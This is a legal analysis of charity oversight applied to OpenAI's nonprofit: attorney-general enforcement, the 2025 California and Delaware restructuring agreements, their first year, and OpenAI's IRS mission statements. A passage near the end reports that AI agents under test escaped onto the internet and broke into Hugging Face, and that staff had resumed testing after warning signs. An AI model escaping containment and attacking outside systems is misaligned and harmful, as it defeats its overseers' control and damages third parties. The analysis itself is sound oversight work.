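In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used movements in Hershey's share price to estimate that blocking the sale cost the trust roughly $850 million. The trust existed mainly for the children, who would have benefited from a higher price and a safer mix of investments, even if, as a defender of Fisher could argue, Milton Hershey had built the town as well as the school and would have wanted the company to stay.

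Fisher's argument would have been harder to make in California, where *Holt* rejected a general test of public benefit. That ruling would limit an attorney general who wanted an AI charity to keep jobs in the state at the expense of its mission.

### New York's cases against insiders

New York's two best-known recent charity cases were about people who used a nonprofit's money for themselves.

The Donald J. Trump Foundation was a small charity that Donald Trump controlled. In September 2016, after *The Washington Post* published a series of reports about the foundation, the New York attorney general's office ordered it to stop raising money in the state because it had not registered to do so. The office sued in June 2018, accusing Trump of using the foundation's money to settle legal claims against his businesses and of letting his presidential campaign direct a fundraiser for veterans' charities.

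The Trump Foundation agreed in December 2018 to dissolve under court supervision. In November 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million for breaching his duties. That money and the roughly $1.8 million the foundation had left went to eight charities.

The case against the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, was much larger. The NRA was founded in New York in 1871 and was still a New York nonprofit when Attorney General Letitia James sued it in August 2020. She accused its leaders of spending millions of dollars on themselves and their associates, and asked the court to dissolve the organisation.

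In March 2022 the judge dismissed the request for dissolution because the alleged wrongdoing had mainly hurt the NRA and its members, not the wider public. The rest of the case went to trial, and in February 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, the NRA's longtime leader, had cost it $5.4 million. He had already repaid some of it and owed about $4.35 million more. The jury also ordered a former treasurer to pay $2 million. The judge later barred LaPierre from paid posts at the NRA for ten years but declined to appoint an independent monitor.

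In both cases the state had bank records, contracts and receipts, and a court could calculate what each defendant owed. The state would find it harder to prove that a board has given up on openness or safety, because directors can usually give some reason why their decision served the mission.

### Why a drift in mission seldom leads to a case

Regulators describe a similar pattern. At a national conference in 2023, state charity officials described cases about sales of substantial charitable assets, deals with for-profit companies, restrictions on gifts, and the duties of trustees, according to a summary by the law firm Venable, *Highlights of the 2023 NAAG/NASCO Annual Conference* (2023). When Lott and colleagues interviewed officials from 39 offices, 62% named fundraising abuses among their most common areas of enforcement. Governance and the enforcement of trusts each came up in 36% of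 the interviews.

Trust enforcement by attorneys general often concerns a charity's purpose. They tend to enforce a purpose when a document clearly specifies what particular property is for and someone is about to use it differently. California's attorney general opposed the Queen of Angels plan, which involved leasing out a hospital, but declined to act in *Holt*, where the college was not selling anything.

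Many offices do not find out when a charity changes its purpose. Of the 44 attorney general's offices that Lott and colleagues reviewed, only 14% required notice when a charity amended its articles, while 43% required notice of a merger.

*Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), an article by a group of charity regulators, describes how New York's regulators searched Form 990 data for charities that reported loans to their directors or officers, which New York law forbids, and sent them violation notices. Software could similarly flag a mission statement that no longer contains the word "safely". But unlike such a loan, a change of wording may be lawful, so someone would still have to investigate.

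### How many people do this work

Few offices have the staff to look into such changes. Lott and colleagues counted about 355 people supervising charities in 48 states and other US jurisdictions.

| Full-time staff, or the equivalent | Share of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 31% |
| 1 to 2.9 | 21% |
| 3 to 4.9 | 15% |
| 5 to 9.9 | 15% |
| 10 or more | 19% |

The researchers collected these figures in 2013 and 2014. The Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project*, which continues this research, lists no newer national staffing survey among its publications. The exact numbers are probably out of date, but more recent evidence does not suggest that the situation has improved much. Atkins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that state resources for overseeing charities had stayed largely the same, although more than 300,000 new organisations gained tax exemption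 between 2020 and 2023. As charity regulators, they have an interest in larger budgets, but they also know the work first-hand.

California has one of the more developed systems, with its own registry and a team of lawyers and auditors. It also has far more to supervise than most states. In 2017 its registry listed about 135,000 charities, with assets of roughly $900 billion.

An attorney general's office can hire outside experts for a major case, as Delaware's did when it hired a financial adviser and independent lawyers for the OpenAI review. Hiring them is easier to justify for one large transaction than for years of checking whether a charity keeps its promises. A 2018 Urban Institute analysis found that an office's staffing was related to the range of enforcement it carried out.

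### What elected officials stand to gain

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California and Delaware. Elections can encourage an official to take on a powerful organisation that a civil servant might leave alone, but they can also influence which organisations the official pursues.

An attorney general can have political motives and still bring a good case. Fisher had an obvious political reason to side with Hershey's workers two months before an election for governor. James had called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for attorney general in 2018. The NRA argued that James's case was political retaliation, but the judge dismissed that claim, and the jury found serious misconduct.

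The greater danger to a promise about AI safety may be that enforcing it wins few votes. Townspeople understand a factory closing, and donors understand a charity's boss spending their money on private flights. A reworded purpose clause is harder to explain in a campaign, and no particular group of voters loses money because of it. Interest in enforcement may grow as more voters worry about AI, but an official could respond by supporting new legislation instead of enforcing an existing certificate of incorporation.

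### What an office can win by bargaining

Attorneys general can use their discretion to bargain for terms that a court would be unlikely to order, which is a good answer to the criticism that they rarely sue.

State attorneys general do most of their charity supervision outside court. Lott and colleagues found that 98% of offices used correspondence to deal with problems, 88% used settlements and 79% used court action such as injunctions, but they did not measure how often each office used each method. According to Atkins and colleagues, many settlements are filed with a court that can enforce them later. Regulators prefer to resolve problems quietly because a public case can frighten off donors and hurt the people the charity serves.

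Attorneys general can bargain for terms that a judge deciding whether trustees had breached their duties would have less freedom to set. California's attorney general, for example, can consent to a hospital sale on condition that the buyer keeps an emergency room open or continues to treat patients who cannot pay. Similarly, the 2025 agreements with OpenAI gave a nonprofit committee power to halt the release of a model, which the 2020 purpose clause did not require.

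Sometimes an attorney general does not need to negotiate. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013 with around $18 billion in debt, its creditors wanted the city to sell the collection of the Detroit Institute of Arts, then valued at about $4.6 billion. Michigan's attorney general issued an opinion that the museum held the art in a charitable trust. The bankruptcy court approved a plan that kept the collection intact and wrote that the attorney general's side "would almost certainly prevail" if the question went to trial.

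Bargaining has drawbacks for the public. The talks are usually private, and a settlement gives later courts no ruling to follow. If the charity breaks the agreement, the attorney general's office that negotiated it normally decides whether to enforce it, and a new attorney general may have other priorities.

An attorney general's office also needs something to bargain with. Blue Cross needed the state's approval to complete its conversion, and the hospitals needed consent to sell. OpenAI wanted both attorneys general to accept its 2025 restructuring because investors had made billions of dollars conditional on it. OpenAI needed nothing from either office in 2020, when it removed open source from its purpose clause.

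## The 2025 agreements between OpenAI and two attorneys general

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in return for about twenty commitments on control, safety and reporting. OpenAI agreed to let the nonprofit keep appointing the company's directors and to shield safety decisions from financial pressure. The attorneys general did not get a veto over later changes, and OpenAI's directors decide what several of the commitments mean in practice.

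### From the first plan to the October deal

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024. California probably started earlier, because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

OpenAI (2024) announced its first plan on 27 December. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit would continue to exist but would no longer have a controlling role. The two attorneys general would also have lost most of their power over OpenAI, because they supervise charities and this charity would have become a minority shareholder that made grants.

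On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. According to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a freelance journalist's article in Obsolete, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta ten days later that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its existing structure. The revised plan still removed the caps on investors' profits.

By September 2025, news reports had linked several deaths, including suicides, to conversations with ChatGPT. The two attorneys general's offices met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware, in the first week of that month, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. On 5 September, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable". They added that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their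 offices would enforce this, in a passage quoted by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. They also reminded the board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review", according to *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025).

Bonta said OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety to change ChatGPT, because it needed to get through the review, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI announced changes to the way ChatGPT responds to people in mental health crises on 27 October, the date of the California memorandum.

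Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October, and the company's new certificate took effect that day. Obsolete reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank had just approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI.

### Who controls the company

The nonprofit controls the company through a class of shares called Class N. As long as it holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors. Under the California memorandum it can also remove directors, but the memorandum uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint them.

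The difference matters because other shareholders can also remove directors. The company's certificate lets them do so by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). At the time of the restructuring, the other owners held 74% of the shares. If votes were proportional to shares, they could have removed a director whom the nonprofit wanted to keep, but only with Microsoft's support, since they held just 47% without its 27%. The nonprofit would then have chosen the replacement. Investors could use this power to punish a director who seemed too cautious, but they would struggle to take over the board.

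The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, create new shares that vote on directors or change its governance guidelines. It needs the same approval to amend the article of the certificate that contains its mission.

The nonprofit's board may give up the Class N shares at any time, which would end the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors and its approval rights. Giving up the shares is not listed among the events that require 21 days' notice to California's attorney general, but a change of control is, and letting someone else choose the whole board would probably count as one. The nonprofit's directors would also have to show that the decision served the mission, and an attorney general could sue them if it did not.

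Neither list names a stock market listing. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain (2026), in an update on OpenAI's compliance, called on the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive the listing. Selling ordinary shares need not affect those powers. But if investors or underwriters objected to a charity choosing the whole board, the nonprofit would face pressure to give up its Class N shares at the time of the listing.

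In the memorandum's first numbered term, OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in California, a commitment unrelated to control or safety. The introduction refers to the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides there. Obsolete, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that OpenAI executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving the state. Staying is good for Bonta's voters, but it does not obviously help a charity meant to benefit all of humanity. The drafters seem to have seen this problem, because the promise does not apply where it conflicts with the mission or the directors' duties.

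### The rule that safety decisions may serve only the mission

The most important safety term, in the company's certificate, requires directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On everything else, they balance the mission against profit, as directors of other public benefit corporations do.

Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready and a rival is about to release a similar one, but OpenAI's testers want another month to find out whether criminals could use the model to attack power grids. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the sales lost in that month against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not count the lost sales. They could still argue that an early release serves the mission, for example because the public would benefit from the model or a less careful company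 would otherwise take the lead. Such arguments are easy to make at an AI company, so the rule restricts the directors' stated reasons more than their decisions.

OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security issues". The term covers everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but its limits are unclear. It surely includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, and it might include the budget for that testing or the terms of a military contract. Not For Private Gain faulted the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where a company may profit by opposing laws that would make AI safer.

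### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, can require the company to reduce a risk. It can also halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can do either without going to court or proving that the company broke a rule.

The committee's power rests on documents that the public cannot read. One is a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, which sets out the committee's authority. Another is a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments to it. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, though the memorandum does not specify how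 far in advance.

The committee oversees the development and release of models, but the strongest measure the California memorandum names is halting a release. A model can do harm before its release. To stop a training run, the committee would have to rely on its general power to require "mitigation measures" or on any powers in the unpublished documents.

The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives whatever safety information the board receives. If managers do not tell the board about a problem, the chair will not learn of it through this right, and the nonprofit would have to know enough to ask about it.

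The memorandum is much weaker on chatbot safety than the September letter. It says OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but sets no standard and names no measure, so almost any action would satisfy it. The officials may have gained more from the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT during the talks than from this sentence.

### What OpenAI must tell the attorneys general

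The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware law does not require public benefit corporations to report to the public. The memorandum lets OpenAI decide what the report contains.

Members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings. The public does not learn what the two sides discuss or whether the meetings take place.

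The notice requirement is more exact. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the mission in the company's certificate;
- a change to the certificate that takes away the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares;
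- moving either headquarters out of California.

The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed. An official who needs more time can therefore point to missing information to show that the 21 days have not started. The attorney general can also hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

The California memorandum lets the attorney general review a proposed change and make a "determination", but no term requires the nonprofit to wait for a favourable one. If Bonta disliked a change, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a judge to block it before the 21-day notice period ended.

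The list also does not clearly cover deleting the safety-only rule from the certificate. The deletion would need the nonprofit's approval, because the rule is in the same article as the mission. But if the mission's wording stayed the same, the deletion would not clearly be "a change to the PBC mission", and OpenAI could argue that it owed no notice. Bonta would have a good reply, because OpenAI represented to him that the certificate contains the rule, and he relied on that when he agreed not to object. However, he might have to make the argument after the change had taken effect.

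### Which terms are firm

A judge could look at a document or a list of directors and decide whether OpenAI had broken some of these terms. Other terms require a judgment that the memorandum leaves to OpenAI, at least initially.

| Subject | Terms a court could check easily | Terms that leave OpenAI room |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | It may give up the shares that carry this right |
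| Independence | A majority of the company's directors are not employees or managers | The company's board decides whether their outside interests matter |
| Safety | The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board | "Safety and security issues" has no published definition |
| Young users | None | OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" |
| Information | A public report at least yearly; 21 days' notice of listed changes | The report's contents |
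| Resources | The company helps the nonprofit free of charge | The help must be what the nonprofit "reasonably requires" |

The commitment in the last row is stronger than it looks, because the nonprofit's board has the final word if the nonprofit and the company disagree about what the nonprofit needs. The nonprofit can call on the company's staff, research and models, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's consent. But the arrangement only works if the nonprofit's directors want the help.

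### How California could enforce the memorandum

Only the nonprofit and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum, although many of its terms describe what OpenAI's company will do. A lawyer at one of OpenAI's operating businesses signed for the nonprofit.

If the company broke a term, California's clearest contract claim would therefore be against the nonprofit. For example, if the company didn't publish the yearly report, the attorney general could ask the Superior Court in San Francisco to order the nonprofit to make the company publish it. The nonprofit could hardly argue that it lacked the power to do so, since it can replace the company's directors.

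The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. A court could order OpenAI to keep its promises, but damages would be hard to calculate because California loses no obvious sum of money when a charity's directors skip a meeting or a safety committee lacks staff.

OpenAI's representations give the attorney general a second route. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that the condition had not been met and challenge the restructuring. A judge would be reluctant to unwind it after investors had put in tens of billions of dollars, so he could more realistically use the argument to bargain for new terms.

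The agreement has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. However, OpenAI and a future attorney general could agree to end it without a judge's approval or a public hearing.

The memorandum gives outsiders no right to sue. Contract law sometimes lets a person sue over an agreement made for that person's benefit, but these terms "apply only to the Parties", so an OpenAI user or a safety group would probably lose such a suit. They can only write to the attorney general. According to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits and other groups, has done so, requesting an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a check on whether OpenAI is complying with the memorandum.

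The safety-only rule would be harder to enforce than the yearly report. Because the rule is in the company's certificate, it binds the company's directors directly, and the nonprofit could remove a director who broke it. Some stockholders might be able to sue, but the rule exists to stop directors from favouring stockholders, so few would have a reason to. An attorney general would mostly have to act through the nonprofit, by arguing that its directors breached their own duty by letting the company put money before safety. Nearly all of those directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be defending their failure to correct their own decisions.

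A violation would also be hard to prove, because directors seldom record that they approved a risky release for the money. *Not For Private Gain* suggested that the attorneys general require the committee to document its reasons for each important decision at the time, but the memorandum does not require this.

### How Delaware's terms differ

The commitments that Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured are nearly the same as California's. Not For Private Gain matched nineteen of the California terms to paragraphs in Delaware's Statement of No Objection. The two unmatched terms concern OpenAI's headquarters and its charitable assets in California. Delaware also does not need notice of a move out of California.

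California has a signed contract that names a court and includes a rule on termination. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, instead issued a statement that she did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, on the condition that the company kept its commitments. If OpenAI broke one, she could argue that the condition had failed. She could also sue the nonprofit's directors for breach of duty. She could have done that without the statement, but the commitments would help her case because they give a court specific promises to measure the directors against. Jennings told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

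Delaware's wording on the OpenAI Charter is stronger than California's. In the California memorandum, OpenAI promises to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles" the company will use. The Delaware Department of Justice described a commitment to use those principles in carrying out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this commitment one of the key concessions.

In one of those principles, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain describes this commitment as highly valuable but points out that it would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's certificate. The certificate does not include it. Even with Delaware's stronger wording, an attorney general would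 have to show that a rival was close enough to building artificial general intelligence and careful enough about safety, and OpenAI's directors could dispute both.

### Whether the officials got a good deal

Critics and OpenAI compare the deal with different starting points. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. It also considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, because the nonprofit previously had more power and a greater claim on future profits. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

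| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
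| Nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No |

The second row calls for some caution. The nonprofit's earlier control was stronger on paper, but staff and Microsoft forced its board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023. A narrower power that people use could protect the public better than a broad one that they can't use. Not For Private Gain made a similar point about the attorneys general, who now supervise less of OpenAI's business but have specific terms to check and regular meetings where they can raise them.

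The financial terms are difficult to judge. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many. It also has not published the old profit caps in enough detail to show what the nonprofit gave up. Obsolete argued that the caps would have been worth far more to the public if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, and that investors would not have fought to remove them unless they thought such profits were possible.

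The right to extra shares also gives the nonprofit a reason to want fast growth, because it becomes much richer if the company grows tenfold in time. The committee that can stop a release belongs to this same nonprofit. The incentive remains even though the safety-only rule forbids directors to consider the possible gain from the shares.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, its announcement of the new structure, OpenAI claimed "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The nonprofit's power to appoint all of the company's directors supports the claim, since the outside trust at Anthropic elects only a majority. But Anthropic's trustees are not on its board, while nearly all the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit are also on the company's board.

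### OpenAI's first year under the agreements

OpenAI kept most of the commitments that outsiders could check. In September 2026, eleven months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain assessed twenty of them. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, because nothing public suggested otherwise. It considered three potentially broken: the safety-only rule, resources for the nonprofit and the independence of the company's directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

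OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one nonprofit director besides Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, did not sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced AI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government job, he planned to stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

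Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's version of the term, which requires at least two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. Read literally, California's version might have required an existing director to leave the company's board. It would be odd for an attorney general to insist on this, because a newcomer with expertise in AI safety does more for the nonprofit's independence than a long-serving director who leaves the company's board but stays on the nonprofit's.

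Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on the company's board too after Christiano joined. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". That is a fair description, because OpenAI supplied the two separate directors the officials had agreed to accept, but a majority of the nonprofit's board can still outvote those two on whether to remove a company director or give up the special shares.

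The directors' business interests make the overlap more worrying. In July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of two banks that are its customers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at that point as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The report card added an example from documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. None of this necessarily breaks the promise of an independent majority, because the company's board decides which interests could compromise a director's judgment.

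OpenAI had published no yearly report on its progress towards the mission when Not For Private Gain reviewed its record in September 2026. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but 28 October marked one year since the restructuring. The group wanted the report to explain how OpenAI defines safety and security issues and how often the committee had stepped in, but the memorandum requires neither.

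Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models and that he had met no resistance. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers want. OpenAI has not identified the models or explained the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee caught serious dangers or asked for minor extra tests.

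The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for its grants and general operations. As of September, it had no chief executive and had announced no staff to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit the final say on safety.

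The report card overstates the memorandum, however, in claiming that it requires the nonprofit to staff its committee properly. The memorandum requires the company to provide what the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the nonprofit never asked for staff, the company may not have breached the memorandum, and the better complaint is that the nonprofit's directors neglected their duty to the mission.

Its claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission also needs correcting. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its tax return, but the memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate. The certificate still includes the word, though in a clause that imposes no duty.

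The safety terms faced their hardest test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

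These were decisions about safety and security, so if they reached the company's directors, the directors should have considered only the mission. But the rule binds only directors, and engineers may have made the decisions without them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

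An attorney general could use the agreements to learn about the attack, either by raising it at a quarterly meeting or by investigating whether the nonprofit's directors did their duty. California Attorney General Bonta used other laws to try to punish it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 against both the nonprofit and the company, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes on its first page.

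## What a charity tells the IRS, and what it is held to

The IRS can revoke the tax exemption of OpenAI's nonprofit, tax insiders who take too much from it, and fine it for faulty tax returns. It cannot order the nonprofit to publish its research or delay a dangerous model, so OpenAI's statements to the IRS about openness and safety matter mostly as evidence that others can use.

### Form 1023 and the IRS's ruling

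On Form 1023, a new charity describes its plans, sets out a budget and discloses its dealings with insiders. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury. In its 2016 application, OpenAI stated its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI’s long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024).

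If the IRS approves the application, it sends the charity a letter recognising the exemption. The charity can rely on the letter only if the application was accurate and the facts remain materially as described. If the charity's character, purposes or methods later change in a way inconsistent with exemption, it can no longer rely on the letter, and the IRS can revoke the exemption back to the date of the change.

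The letter does not require the charity to carry out its plans. Suppose an AI lab tells the IRS that it will publish all its code, then stops after three years. It keeps its exemption if it still qualifies for some other reason, such as giving its products to schools. If it no longer qualifies, it may owe tax, but it can still keep the code secret.

OpenAI's nonprofit has changed greatly since 2016 without losing its tax exemption. In 2018 it had 113 employees and spent $51.5 million, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which displays data from the nonprofit's tax return. For 2024, OpenAI reported one employee and $7.8 million in spending, nearly all of it on grants.

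### What Form 990 asks each year

On Form 990, a charity reports whether it has started, stopped or significantly changed any programmes, whether it has significantly changed its governing documents since its last return, and whether any insider received an excess benefit. It has to explain any "yes" answer, but the IRS does not rule on the reported changes.

The mission statement is easier to change than the certificate. Under the procedure described in the 2024 return, an audit committee of independent directors approves the return, and every director receives a copy before OpenAI files it. The directors therefore had the chance to object to the new mission statement, but unlike an amendment to the certificate, it did not require their vote.

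Readers can also misdate a change in a return's wording, because a return is signed after the year it covers. OpenAI signed its returns for 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2024 in November of the following year. Its 2018 return was the first to omit the promise of openness, but an officer signed it on 15 November 2019, eight months after OpenAI created its for-profit partnership. The omission may therefore reflect the new structure rather than a decision made in 2018.

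### OpenAI's mission statements from 2016 to 2024

The table combines the wording of OpenAI's returns with the year-by-year text in Willison (2026), *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

| Tax year | Main aim | Promise of openness | Words about safety | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | To advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "openly share our plans and capabilities" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
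| 2018 and 2019 | Same | None | Same | Yes |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | None | Same | Yes |
| 2021 | To build "general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | None | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022 and 2023 | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | None | "safely", as well as the 2021 words | Yes |
| 2024 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | None | No |

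Until 2021, OpenAI's stated goal was to help the world build safe AI, which it could have done by funding or publishing research. That year the goal changed to developing and deploying the technology itself, which is much closer to what a company selling AI products does.

### What the missing words show

Ebrahim, the Tufts professor, thinks the deletion of "safely" shows that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of product safety. Ebrahim argues in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that OpenAI's board has apparently abandoned its safety mission and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this.

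He is right that the mission's central sentence does not mention safety. But the 2024 return is only weak evidence that the board abandoned safety. Its account of the year's work still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and describes the nonprofit setting up its Safety and Security Committee. Judging by the purposes the nonprofit listed, about $6.3 million of its $7.6 million in grants went to research on AI safety. That is small next to a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it was most of what the nonprofit spent.

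The 2024 return also shows signs of careless editing. It describes the nonprofit as "the governing body for all of OpenAI Foundation", which is the nonprofit's own new name. Someone probably replaced "OpenAI" with "OpenAI Foundation" throughout an older text. Cutting the mission statement to one line was presumably deliberate, but other changes in wording may not reflect a strategy.

An earlier deletion may deserve more attention. In its 2022 return, OpenAI wrote that its related companies were "legally bound" to pursue the mission, including by following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit". The 2023 return still said the companies were legally bound to the mission but left out those principles. Neither return created or removed such a duty, which would have to come from the companies' own governing documents. But in the 2023 return, OpenAI no longer told the public that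 safety was part of the companies' legal obligation.

### Errors in the press coverage

All the mission statements from 2016 to 2023 contained the word "safe", but only those for 2022 and 2023 contained "safely". Gioino, however, wrote that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing. There were six versions, and so five changes, though Gioino counted six changes.

A more serious mistake is to treat the mission statement on the tax return as the nonprofit's legal purpose, which is set by its certificate of incorporation. The only change to the governing documents that the 2024 return described was the new name, OpenAI Foundation. The supposedly new mission had been in the certificate, in the same words, since April 2020. For more than five years, OpenAI had summarized its purpose to the IRS in terms that differed from its certificate.

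The documents had also differed on openness. OpenAI omitted the promise to share its plans from the return it signed in November 2019 and reported no change to its governing documents. The open-source clause stayed in the certificate for another five months. A reader relying on the return would have thought the commitment had already ended.

Gioino also described the 2024 return as the last in which "the company" claimed to be tax-exempt. The exemption belongs to the nonprofit and has never covered the for-profit company it controls. The nonprofit filed that return as a 501(c)(3) organisation three weeks after the restructuring. Charity Navigator, which rates charities, still listed the nonprofit as a 501(c)(3) on a page with news alerts from March 2026.

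### The tests for keeping an exemption

One of the two tests a charity has to pass is the organisational test, which requires its governing documents to limit it to exempt purposes and dedicate its assets to those purposes, even if it dissolves. OpenAI could replace "open source" with "distribute" in its certificate and still pass this test, because the new purpose was also charitable.

Under the operational test, a charity's activities must primarily further exempt purposes, and no more than an insubstantial part of them may serve anything else. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which archives the nonprofit's returns, lists the main exempt purposes, including charitable, educational and scientific ones.

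The IRS's operational test compares a charity's activities with the purposes the law allows. An examiner could use the mission statement as evidence, but Willison overstates its importance when he writes that it has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is sticking to its mission. If OpenAI's nonprofit gave up AI and ran soup kitchens, it would abandon its stated mission and still pass the test, though a state attorney general would have much more reason to object than the IRS.

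One tax rule comes closer to requiring openness. Under Treasury regulations, an organisation does not count as doing scientific research in the public interest if it keeps control of a substantial share of the resulting patents, copyrights or processes and does not make them available to the public. OpenAI's 2016 plan to share its software under open-source licences fitted this rule.

The rule still could not have forced OpenAI to publish GPT-4. The nonprofit could claim exemption for charitable work other than scientific research. Making results available does not always mean giving them away, so OpenAI could also have argued that licensing its technology to everyone on equal terms was enough. If the IRS had rejected both arguments, it could have revoked the exemption, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to release the model.

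### How the exemption influenced OpenAI's structure

Tax law gave OpenAI a reason to put its mission ahead of profit in its for-profit partnership. When a charity is a partner in a business, the IRS generally treats the charity's share of the partnership's activities as the charity's own. A partnership run mainly for investors could therefore cause the charity to fail the operational test.

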